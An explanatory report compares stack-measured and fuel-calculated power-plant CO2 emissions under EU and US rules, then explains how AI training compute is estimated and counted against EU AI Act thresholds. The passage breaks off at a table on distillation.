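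That laboratory has also compared fuel and exhaust under nearly ideal conditions. It burns natural gas at up to 20 megawatts, and its researchers know the amount of gas to within 0.2%. Bryant and colleagues report that the carbon dioxide measured in the exhaust matched the amount calculated from the gas to within 7%, and to within 2% on average. The flow in a commercial power station is more complicated, and its operators have less time for research.

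### Fuel and stack results for the same plants

Measurements at working power stations point to an uncertainty of about 5%. *Carbon emission uncertainty assessment by CEMS in gas-fired power plants* (Chen, Fu et al., 2025) found 4.8–5.0% for a gas-fired unit in China, mostly from measuring the speed of the gas. Calculating emissions from fuel at a large gas-fired station can be accurate to about 1%. At an American coal-fired unit, the Electric Power Research Institute used the stack instruments to calculate the fuel energy needed per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and estimated the uncertainty at about 5%. *Power Magazine* pointed out that an error that large would hide an efficiency improvement of 2–4%.

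The United States is a good place to test such estimates because the EPA collects stack readings and the Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects fuel records for the same power stations. *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (Ackerman and Sundquist, 2008) matched 2,900 plants for 2004. The national totals differed by only 3.5%, but the average absolute difference for individual plants was 16.9%.

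Instruments don't explain all of that disagreement. For 1,535 plants that burned ordinary fuels, the EPA's figures also came from fuel records, and the two agencies still differed by 5.5% on average. The gap fell to 1.9% among plants that sold only electricity. For the 828 plants with stack instruments, the average difference was 16.6%, and the stack figures were 5.4% higher on average. Bryant and colleagues cite a similar comparison for 2005, covering more than 1,000 plants that burned coal or heavy oil, in which the differences had a standard deviation of 20%.

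Quick removed many of the complications. He compared 210 coal-fired plants for 2009 and left out those that sold heat, ran very little or got more than 1% of their fuel from anything other than coal. The plants he kept generated more than two-thirds of the country's coal-fired electricity. The stack results were 0.7% lower than the fuel results on average, and the differences for individual plants varied by ±10.8% (two standard deviations). If the differences follow a bell curve, the typical gap was about 4%, a quarter of what Ackerman and Sundquist found. This suggests that much of the disagreement in the earlier study came from bookkeeping and unusual plants.

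An average difference close to zero is reassuring for national totals but does not prove that either method is unbiased. Quick assumed that all the carbon in the fuel burned, which he estimated made his fuel figures 0.3–4.4% too high, depending on the plant. He also left out carbon dioxide from the limestone and similar materials that plants use to remove sulphur, which made the figures 0.4% too low on average. On balance the fuel figures were probably a little too high, so the stack figures may have been too.

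### Which method was wrong?

To find out which results were wrong, Quick divided each plant's emissions by the electricity it generated. The average rates were nearly the same, 2,062 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour from the stack data and 2,074 from the fuel data. But the stack rates varied more from plant to plant, with a standard deviation of 178 pounds compared with 137. Random error adds to the real variation between plants, so the wider spread suggested that the stack data contained more random error.

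He then used an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If a plant has an unusually high reading, part of the reason is probably an error, so a second, independent measurement will tend to be closer to the average. Random error in the quantity on the horizontal axis of a graph therefore flattens the line of best fit. If the two methods' errors are independent of each other and of the true rate, the slope is

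slope = variance of the true rates / (variance of the true rates + variance of the errors on the horizontal axis)

With the fuel rates on the horizontal axis, the slope was 1.01, which implies almost no random error in the fuel data. With the stack rates on the horizontal axis, the slope was 0.60, so about 40% of the variance in the stack rates was error. That error has a standard deviation of about 113 pounds, or 5.5% of the average rate. Two standard deviations are about ±11%, enough to account for the whole disagreement of ±10.8%.

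The argument is strong, but it has limits. With 210 plants, the slope of 1.01 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.11, so the data would also fit fuel errors of up to about ±4%. Quick also estimated each plant's emission factor from the origin and quality of its coal, which tends to pull plants toward the average for their type of coal. This makes the fuel rates vary too little, an error the argument misses because it does not flatten the line. But he put the error in the emission factors at only ±1.3%, which is too small to reverse the result.

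Quick also worked out how accurate the fuel calculation could be, starting with a single shipment.

| Source of error in the fuel calculation | Size | Does it shrink over many shipments? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the coal | ±0.25% | Yes |
| Taking and preparing the sample | ±1.0% | Yes |
| Measuring the energy content | ±1.0% | Yes |
| Emission factor | ±1.3% | No |
| Change in the stockpile | ±7.1% of the change | No |

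The stockpile figure comes from two surveys, each accurate to about ±5%, so their combined error is about ±7.1% (√(5² + 5²)). At a typical plant the change in stock was about 5% of the coal burned, so the surveys contributed an error of only about 0.35%. All the errors combine to about ±2.0% for one shipment and about ±1.4% for a plant that received 100 shipments in the year. Nearly all of the ±1.4% comes from the emission factor.

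Across the 210 plants, the error averaged ±1.6% and ranged from ±1.3% to ±7.2%. Quick's formula gives an error as high as 7.2% only if the coal delivered and the coal burned differ by almost a year's consumption. Missing delivery records are a more likely cause than a stockpile that large, and Quick notes that plants did not consistently report coal that came through transfer stations. He calls all these figures minimums because they leave out biases, such as surveyors misjudging the level of the ground under the coal.

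The emissions figures calculated from fuel could easily be more accurate. Quick had to estimate emission factors because American plants did not report the carbon content of their coal. If laboratories had measured carbon in the samples they were already taking, the average error would have fallen to ±1.0%. At $200 for each of about 23,300 shipments, the measurements would have cost about $4.7 million a year nationwide.

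The audits caused some of the stack errors. Quick looked at the 112 plants whose testers had used only one method to check the flow. The stack results were significantly higher than the fuel results where testers had used Method 2, and significantly lower where they had corrected for slower gas near the wall, which suggests that the correction went too far. This fits NIST's finding that the choice of probe and procedure can move the result by several percent. But biased audits explained less than half of the extra variation in the stack data, and Quick did not find what caused the rest. He suggested that chance errors in the audits might contribute, because a mistake made during an audit stays in the readings until the next audit.

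Other researchers reached different conclusions. Quick cites a 2009 conference paper by Evans and colleagues, which compared tests of varying length at unnamed plants and concluded that the stack instruments were more accurate than the fuel calculation. He also cites a 2009 paper by Zimmerman that found both methods prone to error. Quick's own comparison used published data for named plants over a full year, so others could check it. Gurney, Huang and Coltin did so in *Comment on Quick, J.C. 2014. Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S* (2014), and the exchange of letters continued into the following year.

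Gurney later led a broader comparison of the two federal datasets, *Bias present in US federal agency power plant CO2 emissions data* (2016), which found a median difference of less than 3% across all plants. That can still be a problem for a policy that requires small changes. The federal government was then planning to set each state a target for its power stations' emissions, and in a third of the states the two datasets differed by more than 10% of the required cut, according to Arizona State University's *Inaccurate emissions numbers undermine Clean Power Plan* (2016). If a state had to cut emissions by 20%, a 2% difference in its total would equal 10% of the cut. Gurney said in Arizona State University's *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds* (2016) that nobody could enforce a policy with errors that large. But the United States had been trading sulphur dioxide allowances since the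 1990s using the same flow monitors, so the errors did not prevent a market from working, even if some companies paid too much and others too little.

*Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants* (Quick and Marland, 2019), the newest of these comparisons, attributes the differences to a mixture of systematic and random error. If analysts have the right records, such as which audit method a plant used, they can correct a systematic error years later, but not a random one.

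### Where stack measurement does better

Fuel records show emissions by the month or year, while stack instruments show them by the hour. Scientists who study how carbon moves through the atmosphere need hourly figures, and so would anyone checking measurements from a satellite that passes over a power station for a few seconds. Quick proposed combining the two methods by scaling the hourly readings to match the annual total from fuel. If the example station's instruments gave 2.57 million tonnes and its fuel records 2.44 million, the operator would multiply every hourly figure by 0.95. This works if the instruments are wrong by the same percentage all year. If the error changes with the load, as it did in NIST's simulator, the annual total will be right but some hourly figures will still be wrong.

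Stack measurement also works the same way whatever the plant burns. An operator who calculates emissions from five fuels needs five sets of weights and analyses, but a single pair of instruments covers all five if the gases leave through one stack. An operator who measures also doesn't have to estimate how much carbon stayed in the ash or add the carbon dioxide from limestone separately. For a waste incinerator, where every truckload differs, these advantages can easily outweigh a flow error of a few percent.

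Since 2018, EU rules have also let operators use gas from the stack to work out how much of the carbon is fossil. They collect a sample continuously and have a laboratory measure its carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that living things absorb from the air. The carbon-14 in coal and oil, and therefore in plastic, has decayed away, so the amount in the sample shows what share of the carbon came from recent plants and animals.

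Stack instruments lose this advantage at a plant with many small chimneys, because each chimney would need its own flow monitor and audits. They also miss any gas that escapes through a leak or an open furnace before reaching the stack. A mass balance includes the carbon in that gas, although the operator may not know where it went.

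## Which method emissions law requires

Operators in the EU's carbon market can usually choose whether to calculate their carbon dioxide emissions or measure them. American law gives operators less choice, because the method it requires depends mostly on the fuel and on the instruments a plant already has. Most coal-fired units therefore measure carbon dioxide in the stack, while units that burn gas or oil may calculate it from metered fuel.

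### The choice in the EU

Article 21 of the European Commission's monitoring regulation lets operators calculate their emissions, measure them, or combine the two methods, for example by fitting a CEMS to the main stack and calculating emissions from the smaller boilers. The national authority has to approve the combination, which must not miss any emissions or count any twice. For some industries the regulation prescribes a method, but the operator may still measure instead. An operator that wants to use any other method has to show that the prescribed one is infeasible or too expensive, or that its own is more accurate.

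An operator that measures carbon dioxide must show that its instruments meet an accuracy standard. The standard is stricter for larger plants, and the authority can relax it only within limits.

| Plant's yearly emissions | Required uncertainty for a major stack | Lowest standard the authority may accept |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 tonnes | ±2.5% | ±5% |
| 50,000 to 500,000 tonnes | ±2.5% | ±7.5% |
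| 25,000 to 50,000 tonnes | ±7.5% | ±10% |
| Less than 25,000 tonnes | ±10% | ±10% |

If an operator can't meet even the lowest standard with either method, it may design its own method for the fuels or stacks concerned. It must then work out the uncertainty of its results every year and keep the uncertainty for the whole plant within 2.5%, 5% or 7.5%, depending on the plant's size.

Under the EU's guidelines of 2004 and 2007, calculation was the norm, and an operator that wanted to measure had to show that measuring would be more accurate. The first monitoring regulation replaced the guidelines in 2013 and removed that requirement. In its guidance on stack instruments, the European Commission describes the two methods as being on an "equal footing", so an operator that measures now has to show only that its instruments meet the required standard.

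The preference for calculation lasted a little longer for biomass. The 2012 regulation normally required operators to calculate the biomass share of stack gas from the fuel, on the assumption that nobody could reliably measure it continuously. The 2018 revision allowed carbon-14 analysis of stack samples. The Commission still classes this as calculation, because a laboratory analyses collected samples and no instrument measures the share continuously.

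### Where operators must measure

Operators have to measure nitrous oxide from the production of nitric acid, adipic acid (used to make nylon), glyoxal and glyoxylic acid, because raw-material records don't show how much of the gas escapes. The carbon market doesn't cover the nitrous oxide that forms when a plant burns fuel, so operators don't have to measure it.

The other case is carbon dioxide that a plant captures and sends away for underground storage. The operator may subtract this gas from its emissions but must measure the concentration and flow of the gas it sends. Fuel records show how much carbon entered the plant, but not how much of it went into the pipeline rather than up the stack.

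Small errors in this measurement can greatly change the bill. Suppose the example coal station captured 2 million of its 2.44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and emitted the other 440,000. If its pipeline meter read 2.5% high, the station would subtract 50,000 tonnes too much and report 11% less than it emitted.

An exception applies to carbon dioxide that an operator turns into precipitated calcium carbonate, a white mineral powder used in paper. The operator has to calculate that amount, since the gas is now part of a solid product that can be weighed and analysed.

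The sender and the receiver of gas in a pipeline may both install meters. If the meters' uncertainty can explain the difference between their readings, both companies report the average. Suppose the sender's meter shows 1 million tonnes and the receiver's shows 980,000, and each is accurate to ±2.5%. The difference between the readings has an uncertainty of about 3.5% (√(2.5² + 2.5²)), so a 2% gap is within it and both companies report 990,000 tonnes. If the meters' errors are independent, the average is also more accurate than either reading, at about ±1.8%.

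If the receiver's meter showed 940,000 tonnes, the gap would be too large for the meters' uncertainty to explain. The companies would have to agree on a cautious figure and get the authority to approve it. The verifier would then make sure that the sender had not overstated what it transferred.

### Checking the stack against the fuel

Under Article 46, an operator that measures its emissions usually also has to corroborate the result by calculating the year's emissions from the same sources. None of the accuracy tiers apply to this calculation, so it can be rough, and the operator may use invoices and default factors. An operator that calculates its emissions doesn't have to check the result by measuring in the stack, probably because a CEMS is expensive to install, calibrate and audit, while a plant has its fuel invoices anyway.

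The European Commission gives an example of how a lignite-burning plant might do the check. An employee adds up the lignite on the year's invoices and multiplies the total by the EU's default energy content and emission factor. If the result differs from the CEMS total by more than 5%, the employee and the person who maintains the instruments go through the CEMS data by week or shorter period and correct any errors they find. The 5% threshold is an illustration. Each operator writes its own procedure and summarises it in the monitoring plan that the authority approves.

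If the two totals still differ considerably, the operator reports the CEMS figure, provided it followed its approved plan. The calculation is only a plausibility check, and the operator does not average the two figures, although it would average the readings of two pipeline meters. This rule is reasonable when the calculation uses default factors, which may not suit the plant's fuel. The rule also stops the operator from choosing the lower figure at the end of the year.

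The verifier must always compare the measured values with the corroborating calculation. If a difference between them is unexplained, the verifier has more work to do, which may include interviewing more staff, looking through the records for periods when equipment failed, and comparing the emissions with the plant's output and energy use.

If testers had calibrated the example station's flow monitor with a probe that read 5.5% high, the CEMS would give about 2.57 million tonnes, compared with 2.44 million from the fuel. The gap is 5.2% of the CEMS figure, just enough to start an investigation under the lignite plant's procedure. Reviewing the data week by week works well for a fault that begins on a particular date, such as a leak in a sampling line, but it might not explain this gap, because a calibration error would be present every week. If the gap stayed unexplained, the operator would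 report the higher figure and surrender about 134,000 allowances too many. If the probe had read 4% high, the operator would have surrendered about 98,000 too many, and the gap would have been too small to start an investigation.

Errors in the calculation make the check less sensitive. The EU and American default values for bituminous coal differ by 5%, as much as the threshold in the Commission's example. A gap of 6% could therefore come entirely from unsuitable factors, and a faulty instrument could produce a gap of only 1% if its error happened to match an error in the factors. An operator that already analyses its fuel could use a much lower threshold.

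The rule also gives the CEMS figure priority even where the calculated figure may be more accurate. Quick's comparison of 210 American coal plants found more random error in the stack data than in the fuel data. An EU operator with good fuel records and a doubtful flow monitor would do better to seek approval to use calculation as its main method in future years.

Nitric acid plants don't have to corroborate their nitrous oxide measurements because, according to the Commission, the emissions are "non-stoichiometric". This means that the chemical equation for making the acid does not fix how much nitrous oxide comes out, so a calculation from ammonia purchases would give no useful figure to compare with the measurement.

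The exemption does not cover adipic acid plants, probably because their chemistry is more predictable. The reaction makes roughly one molecule of nitrous oxide for each molecule of adipic acid, or about 300 kilograms per tonne of product. An operator can use its output to estimate how much gas the process made, but it also needs to know how much the abatement equipment destroyed.

Operators don't have to corroborate their measurements of gas sent to storage either. For that gas, the meter at the other end of the pipe can be a better check than a calculation from fuel.

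Even the measured total can include some calculated values. When a flow monitor fails, the operator estimates the flow for the missing hours from a mass or energy balance of the process, then tests the balance on a period of normal operation as long as the gap.

### Why American coal plants measure

American coal plants have instruments that measure carbon dioxide because of efforts to reduce acid rain. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and required the stations to monitor both gases continuously.

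Companies trade sulphur dioxide allowances by the ton, so the government needed to know how many tons each unit emitted. This is hard to calculate from coal records, so coal-fired units got an analyser to measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide and a monitor to measure the flow of gas.

The law set limits on nitrogen oxides per unit of heat in the fuel. A nitrogen oxide analyser alone can't show whether emissions meet such a limit, because extra air in the gas dilutes the nitrogen oxides and lowers the reading. The extra air dilutes the carbon dioxide in the same proportion, so measuring carbon dioxide (or oxygen) with a second analyser lets the operator correct for the dilution.

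Many coal-fired units therefore already had both instruments that a carbon dioxide CEMS needs. The 1990 law also required these power stations to report their carbon dioxide emissions. Federal rules let a coal plant calculate these emissions from the carbon in its coal instead of measuring them, but most plants had little reason to, because the instruments were already running.

Gas-fired and oil-fired units can operate without the flow monitor. Pipeline gas contains very little sulphur, and none of it stays in ash, so a fuel meter and an occasional analysis are enough to calculate sulphur dioxide emissions. The operator can use the same meter reading to calculate carbon dioxide emissions.

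### The greenhouse gas reporting rule

The federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers a much wider range of industries. About 8,200 large emitters must report under it (Chemnick 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). The rule sets out four tiers for fuel-burning plants outside the acid rain program.

| Tier | How the operator finds its carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel quantity × default energy content × default emission factor |
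| 2 | Fuel quantity × measured energy content × default emission factor |
| 3 | Fuel quantity × measured carbon content, converted to carbon dioxide |
| 4 | CEMS |

Any operator may use Tier 4. A large unit has to use it if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can burn fuel at more than 250 million British thermal units an hour (about 73 megawatts of heat), or it burns more than 600 short tons of municipal waste a day.
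- Its main fuel is municipal waste or a solid fossil fuel such as coal.
- It has run for more than 1,000 hours in at least one year since 2005.
- A regulation or the plant's permit already requires it to have a CEMS.
- That system includes a certified gas analyser, of any kind, or a certified flow monitor.
- A regulation or the permit requires regular quality tests of those instruments.

Half of the conditions concern equipment that the plant already has for some other reason, so the rule makes operators use or complete an existing monitoring system but not build a new one. For example, if a large unit has only a sulphur dioxide analyser, its operator must add whatever is needed to measure carbon dioxide. A smaller unit has to use Tier 4 only if it already has both a carbon dioxide analyser and a flow monitor.

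The program's future is uncertain. In September 2025, EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* proposed ending reporting for most industries and suspending it until 2034 for most of the oil and gas industry. Reporting would end permanently for 46 categories of emitter, according to EPA's fact sheet *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). In February 2026, the agency moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal for later decisions.

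Chemnick reported that the agency expected to finish by October, but *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that its overhaul was still pending in August. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond advises in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* that companies may need to stay ready to report to the federal government while also following state programs that could expand.

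Many oil and gas companies publicly urged the agency to keep the program while lobbying against its revised method for methane. Santarsiero quotes an energy analyst who told a trade group in 2023 that companies would have to report emissions that might previously have gone unreported. The revised method could raise reported methane even if no more escaped. One industry consultant expected some companies' reported methane to rise by four to ten times, and another put the increase at about 16%.

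Coal plants would still have to measure carbon dioxide if the program ended, because the 1990 law requires it. In September 2026, the EPA (2026) also announced its decision to repeal most of the 2024 limits on power plants' greenhouse gases. That decision would not end the measurement requirement either, because it concerns how much the plants may emit.

### What decides the method

The rules differ most according to how closely a plant's inputs determine its emissions. The EU allows even its largest coal plants to calculate the carbon dioxide from their fuel, since the carbon that enters must come out. A nitric acid plant of any size has to measure its nitrous oxide, and even a small one can't use the simplified monitoring plan open to other small plants.

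Much of the difference between Europe and the United States comes from the instruments plants already had. Many European plants have stack analysers for air pollutants, but the European Commission notes that these are usually there to show that a pollutant's concentration is below a legal limit, which an operator can do without knowing the weight of gas emitted. Sulphur dioxide trading in the United States required the weight, so coal plants had to install flow monitors. A carbon dioxide CEMS also needs a flow monitor, which is the harder half of the system to get right.

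Emissions rules don't always require measurement, even where plants already have instruments. When China's national carbon market opened in 2021, power stations calculated their emissions from the fuel they burned, although large coal plants there already had stack instruments for other pollutants.

Plant size matters because the value of accuracy rises much faster with emissions than the cost of monitoring does. A 2% error at the example station is about 49,000 tonnes a year, which could justify a better flow monitor or many more coal analyses. At a plant that emits 20,000 tonnes a year, a 2% error is 400 tonnes. The EU lets operators of plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year rely on purchase records and estimated stocks, and doesn't require them to assess the uncertainty of their fuel data.

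A varied fuel supply makes measurement more attractive, and the American rule on measurement treats large waste burners like coal plants. The EU lets the operator choose between measurement and calculation, but an operator that measures may still need fuel records. Carbon-14 in the stack gas can show the share of carbon from biomass, but not whether that biomass meets the sustainability criteria for its emissions to count as zero. If an operator has the required evidence for only some of its biomass, it has to calculate the qualifying share from its fuel records, even when a CEMS measures total emissions.

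## Calculating training compute from model size and data

The architecture-based estimate needs no record of what the chips did. Like a power station's calculation from fuel, it multiplies a recorded quantity by a factor. In symbols, the version for many language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. Developers can do this sum before training starts, which is useful in the EU because the European Commission expects them to estimate whether a model will cross a threshold before they begin a large training run.

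### Where the six comes from

Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. To pass a token through a matrix, the computer multiplies these numbers by the matrix's parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B represents each token with 16,384 numbers. A matrix that turns these into 16,384 new numbers has about 268 million parameters and takes about 537 million operations per token.

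In the backward pass, finding how each parameter affects the prediction error takes another multiplication and addition per parameter. The computer also has to find how the matrix's inputs affect the error, so that it can continue back to the previous layer, and this takes two more operations per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter, which brings the total for both passes to six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) both put the compute for the backward pass at about twice that for the forward pass.

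The formula leaves out the operations that update the parameters. Updating a parameter may take a dozen operations or more, but the computer does it only once per batch of text. Llama's batches reached 16 million tokens, and processing a batch that size takes 96 million operations per parameter, so the update adds almost nothing.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

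6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure as its training budget.

### Long texts

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), uses a more detailed count for the same model and gets 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference comes from attention, the part of each layer that compares each token with the earlier tokens in the text and mixes in information from the relevant ones. These operations multiply the tokens' numbers by each other and not by parameters, so *P* does not capture them. They also grow with the length of the text, because each later token is compared with more earlier ones.

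According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the forward pass for one token takes roughly

2 × *P* + 2 × layers × text length × width

operations, where the width is the length of the list that represents each token. The backward pass doubles both terms, so attention adds the same percentage to the whole of training. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, which gives these figures for one token's forward pass:

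| Length of text | Operations with parameters | Operations in attention | Added by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 810 billion | 34 billion | 4% |
| 131,072 tokens | 810 billion | 541 billion | 67% |

Erben and colleagues estimate that about 5% of Llama's training used the very long texts and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000 tokens. With those shares, attention adds 7.3% overall and brings the total to 4.07 × 10²⁵, almost exactly the detailed figure. Nearly half of the extra compute comes from the 5% of training on long texts. If Meta had used long texts throughout, the true figure would have been about 6.3 × 10²⁵, and the simple formula would have left out 40% of it.

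For a standard design, attention adds a fraction of about

text length / (12 × width)

so the simple formula works well when the width is much larger than a twelfth of the text length. The Commission's guidelines include this test in a footnote, but they compare the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a mistake. A model with a billion parameters would pass the footnote's test on any text shorter than about 12 billion tokens, so the test would never rule out a real model. With the width, some models fail. If a small model has a width of 2,048 and trains on texts of 32,768 tokens, attention adds about 133%, and the true compute is 2.3 times what the formula gives.

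Two careful analysts can therefore publish different figures for the same model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper about training data, uses the simple formula and gets 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.46 × 10²³ FLOP, 31% more, probably because it counts the computation for attention. That gap is slightly larger than the 30% error the EU allows.

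### Which parameters to count

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so *P* should include only the parameters that are active for each token. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B, for example, has about 300 billion parameters but uses about 47 billion for each token. If Baidu had trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the formula would give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with all the parameters and 2.8 × 10²⁴ with the active ones. The first figure is above the EU's upper threshold and the second is far below it. The Commission's version of the formula uses all the parameters, and the Commission recommends it only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

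Developers sometimes freeze part of a model while they train the rest, for example to teach a trained language model to handle images. A frozen parameter usually takes four operations per token instead of six. The computer still uses it in the forward pass and to carry the error back to the parameters being trained, but does not need to calculate how to change it.

Suppose a developer freezes a language model with 70 billion parameters, adds 5 billion new ones and trains on a trillion tokens. This stage takes

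(4 × 70 billion + 6 × 5 billion) × 1 trillion = 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

A developer that counted only the new parameters would get 3 × 10²², which is a tenth of the correct answer and below the EU's lower threshold. The total also depends on where the frozen parameters are. If they all come before the new ones, the computer doesn't have to carry the error back through them, so they take only two operations each and the total falls to 1.7 × 10²³.

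Small models need another correction. A language model first looks up each token's list of numbers in a table, which takes no arithmetic. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so at a width of 16,384 the table holds 2.1 billion parameters, only 0.5% of the 405-billion-parameter model. At a width of 2,048, the same vocabulary needs about 262 million parameters, about a quarter of a one-billion-parameter model. Some models use the table again to choose the next token, which does involve multiplication, so excluding it automatically would be wrong. *Distillation Scaling Laws* warns that ignoring these parameters can bias estimates for small models.

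Very simple number formats raise a harder problem. A design called BitNet uses only one bit for each parameter in the calculation, so additions can replace most of the multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. They get that figure by dividing six by the energy BitNet saves, but the formula counts operations, and an addition is one operation however little energy it uses. The Commission says developers should count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.

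### Which tokens to count

*D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens of data, going through them 164 times. The model therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, and its training took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the size of the dataset as *D* would give about 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 164.

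The size of a dataset in characters or gigabytes isn't enough to calculate training compute, because models split text into tokens differently. In a sample of English, Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Llama 3's tokenizer therefore produces about 20% fewer tokens from the same text, so a model of a given size needs about 20% less compute to train on it.

### When the model generates its own training data

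The formula describes a model that reads existing text and learns from all of it. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Writing a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If the developer then trains on every token the model wrote, the total is eight operations per parameter, compared with six in the formula. If the model writes *k* tokens for each one it trains on, the total is

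(6 + 2*k*) × *P* × *D*

If a model generates 16 answers of equal length to each question and is trained on only the best, the total is 38 operations per parameter, more than six times what the simple formula gives. Scoring the answers with another large model would add more.

The most extreme case Erben and colleagues discuss is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations and used its neural network to judge them. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, 540 times the roughly 10¹¹ FLOP used to train on it. A training pass takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, so generating each move took the equivalent of about 1,600 forward passes. If the program trained on each move once, a calculation that included only the training passes would have missed 99.8% of the compute.

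Language models have been much less lopsided where outsiders could make an estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the compute for pre-training, the long first stage on ordinary text. They put the share for all later stages at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, and thought this might mark a shift in how developers spend compute. At the time, DeepSeek was the only developer of such models that had shared details of its training.

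A later stage can also be very cheap. The research institute AllenAI published its method for Tülu 405B, whose training included learning from pairs of better and worse answers. For every token, the model being trained took six operations per parameter, and a frozen copy used for comparison took two:

8 × (405 × 10⁹) × (150 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 80,000 times less than the original training of a model that size, but it raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. The figure leaves out the compute used to write and grade the answers. Whether that compute should be included depends on what the rule counts.

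### What the rule counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to a recital in the explanatory text at the start of the law, this covers the work a developer does to make a model more capable before releasing it. The recital's examples include fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as pre-training. The former US Executive Order 14110, which had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

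Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test than the recital. They would include a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the current state of that model. AlphaGo Zero's moves meet the second condition, because they were suited to the program's current ability and would have been much less useful to another program. To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks about them.

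Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, favor a broader count. They argue that a narrow count encourages developers to move work out of it, so they would include everything the developer spent in developing the final system, with exceptions for openly available resources and for work done only to reduce risks to society.

| Computation | European Commission (upper threshold) | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
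|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the final model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, even if discarded | No, if other models could use it | Yes |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No | No | Yes |
| Failed experiments | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning only to make the model safer | Yes | Yes | No |

The Commission leaves out failed experiments because they improve the model only through what people learn from them. It also leaves out operations that the chips repeat to save memory, though Casper and colleagues would include them.

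Casper and colleagues don't want to discourage safety training by counting it toward a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues reply, in effect, that it's often difficult to tell safety training from training that makes a model more capable, so an exemption would make the total less meaningful.

### A case where the counts disagree

Synthetic data can put the same model on different sides of the EU's upper threshold. Suppose a developer has a model with 400 billion parameters write 10 trillion tokens of text and keeps the best trillion. It then trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on that trillion and on 12 trillion tokens written by people. If both models are dense, the compute is

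- writing the text: 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion = 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- training the new model: 6 × 100 billion × 13 trillion = 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Under Erben and colleagues' test, only the training counts, because the developer could use the stored text to train any model, so the total is below 10²⁵. The Commission would include both, for a total of about 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the developer would have to notify the Commission.

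The Commission's reading fits the law better than the narrower count does, because the law lists synthetic data generation as something that counts, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. There are still good arguments for the narrower count. An auditor may not be able to tell that a text is synthetic, let alone which model wrote it or how many drafts the developer threw away. Under the Commission's reading, a developer that generates its own data would also report more compute than one that buys equally good data.

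The Commission's rule also has a gap, because it excludes publicly accessible synthetic data. The developer in the example could publish the 10 trillion tokens and bring its total back down to 7.8 × 10²⁴ without changing the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could close this kind of loophole by still counting a resource if the developer itself released it shortly beforehand, for example within six months of starting work on the model.

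The narrower test is also hard to apply consistently. Erben and colleagues include the text a model writes for itself during reinforcement learning, but treat the answers in the Tülu example as reusable, including those written by an earlier version of the same model. Other models could learn something from either kind of text, so the decision depends on how much value the text would lose when used to train another model. A developer close to a threshold has a reason to say it would lose very little.

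### Distillation and merged models

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, called the teacher or parent model. *Scaling with Collapse* shows how much the choice of rule matters for Google's Gemma 3 12B:

| What the total includes | Training compute |
|---|---|
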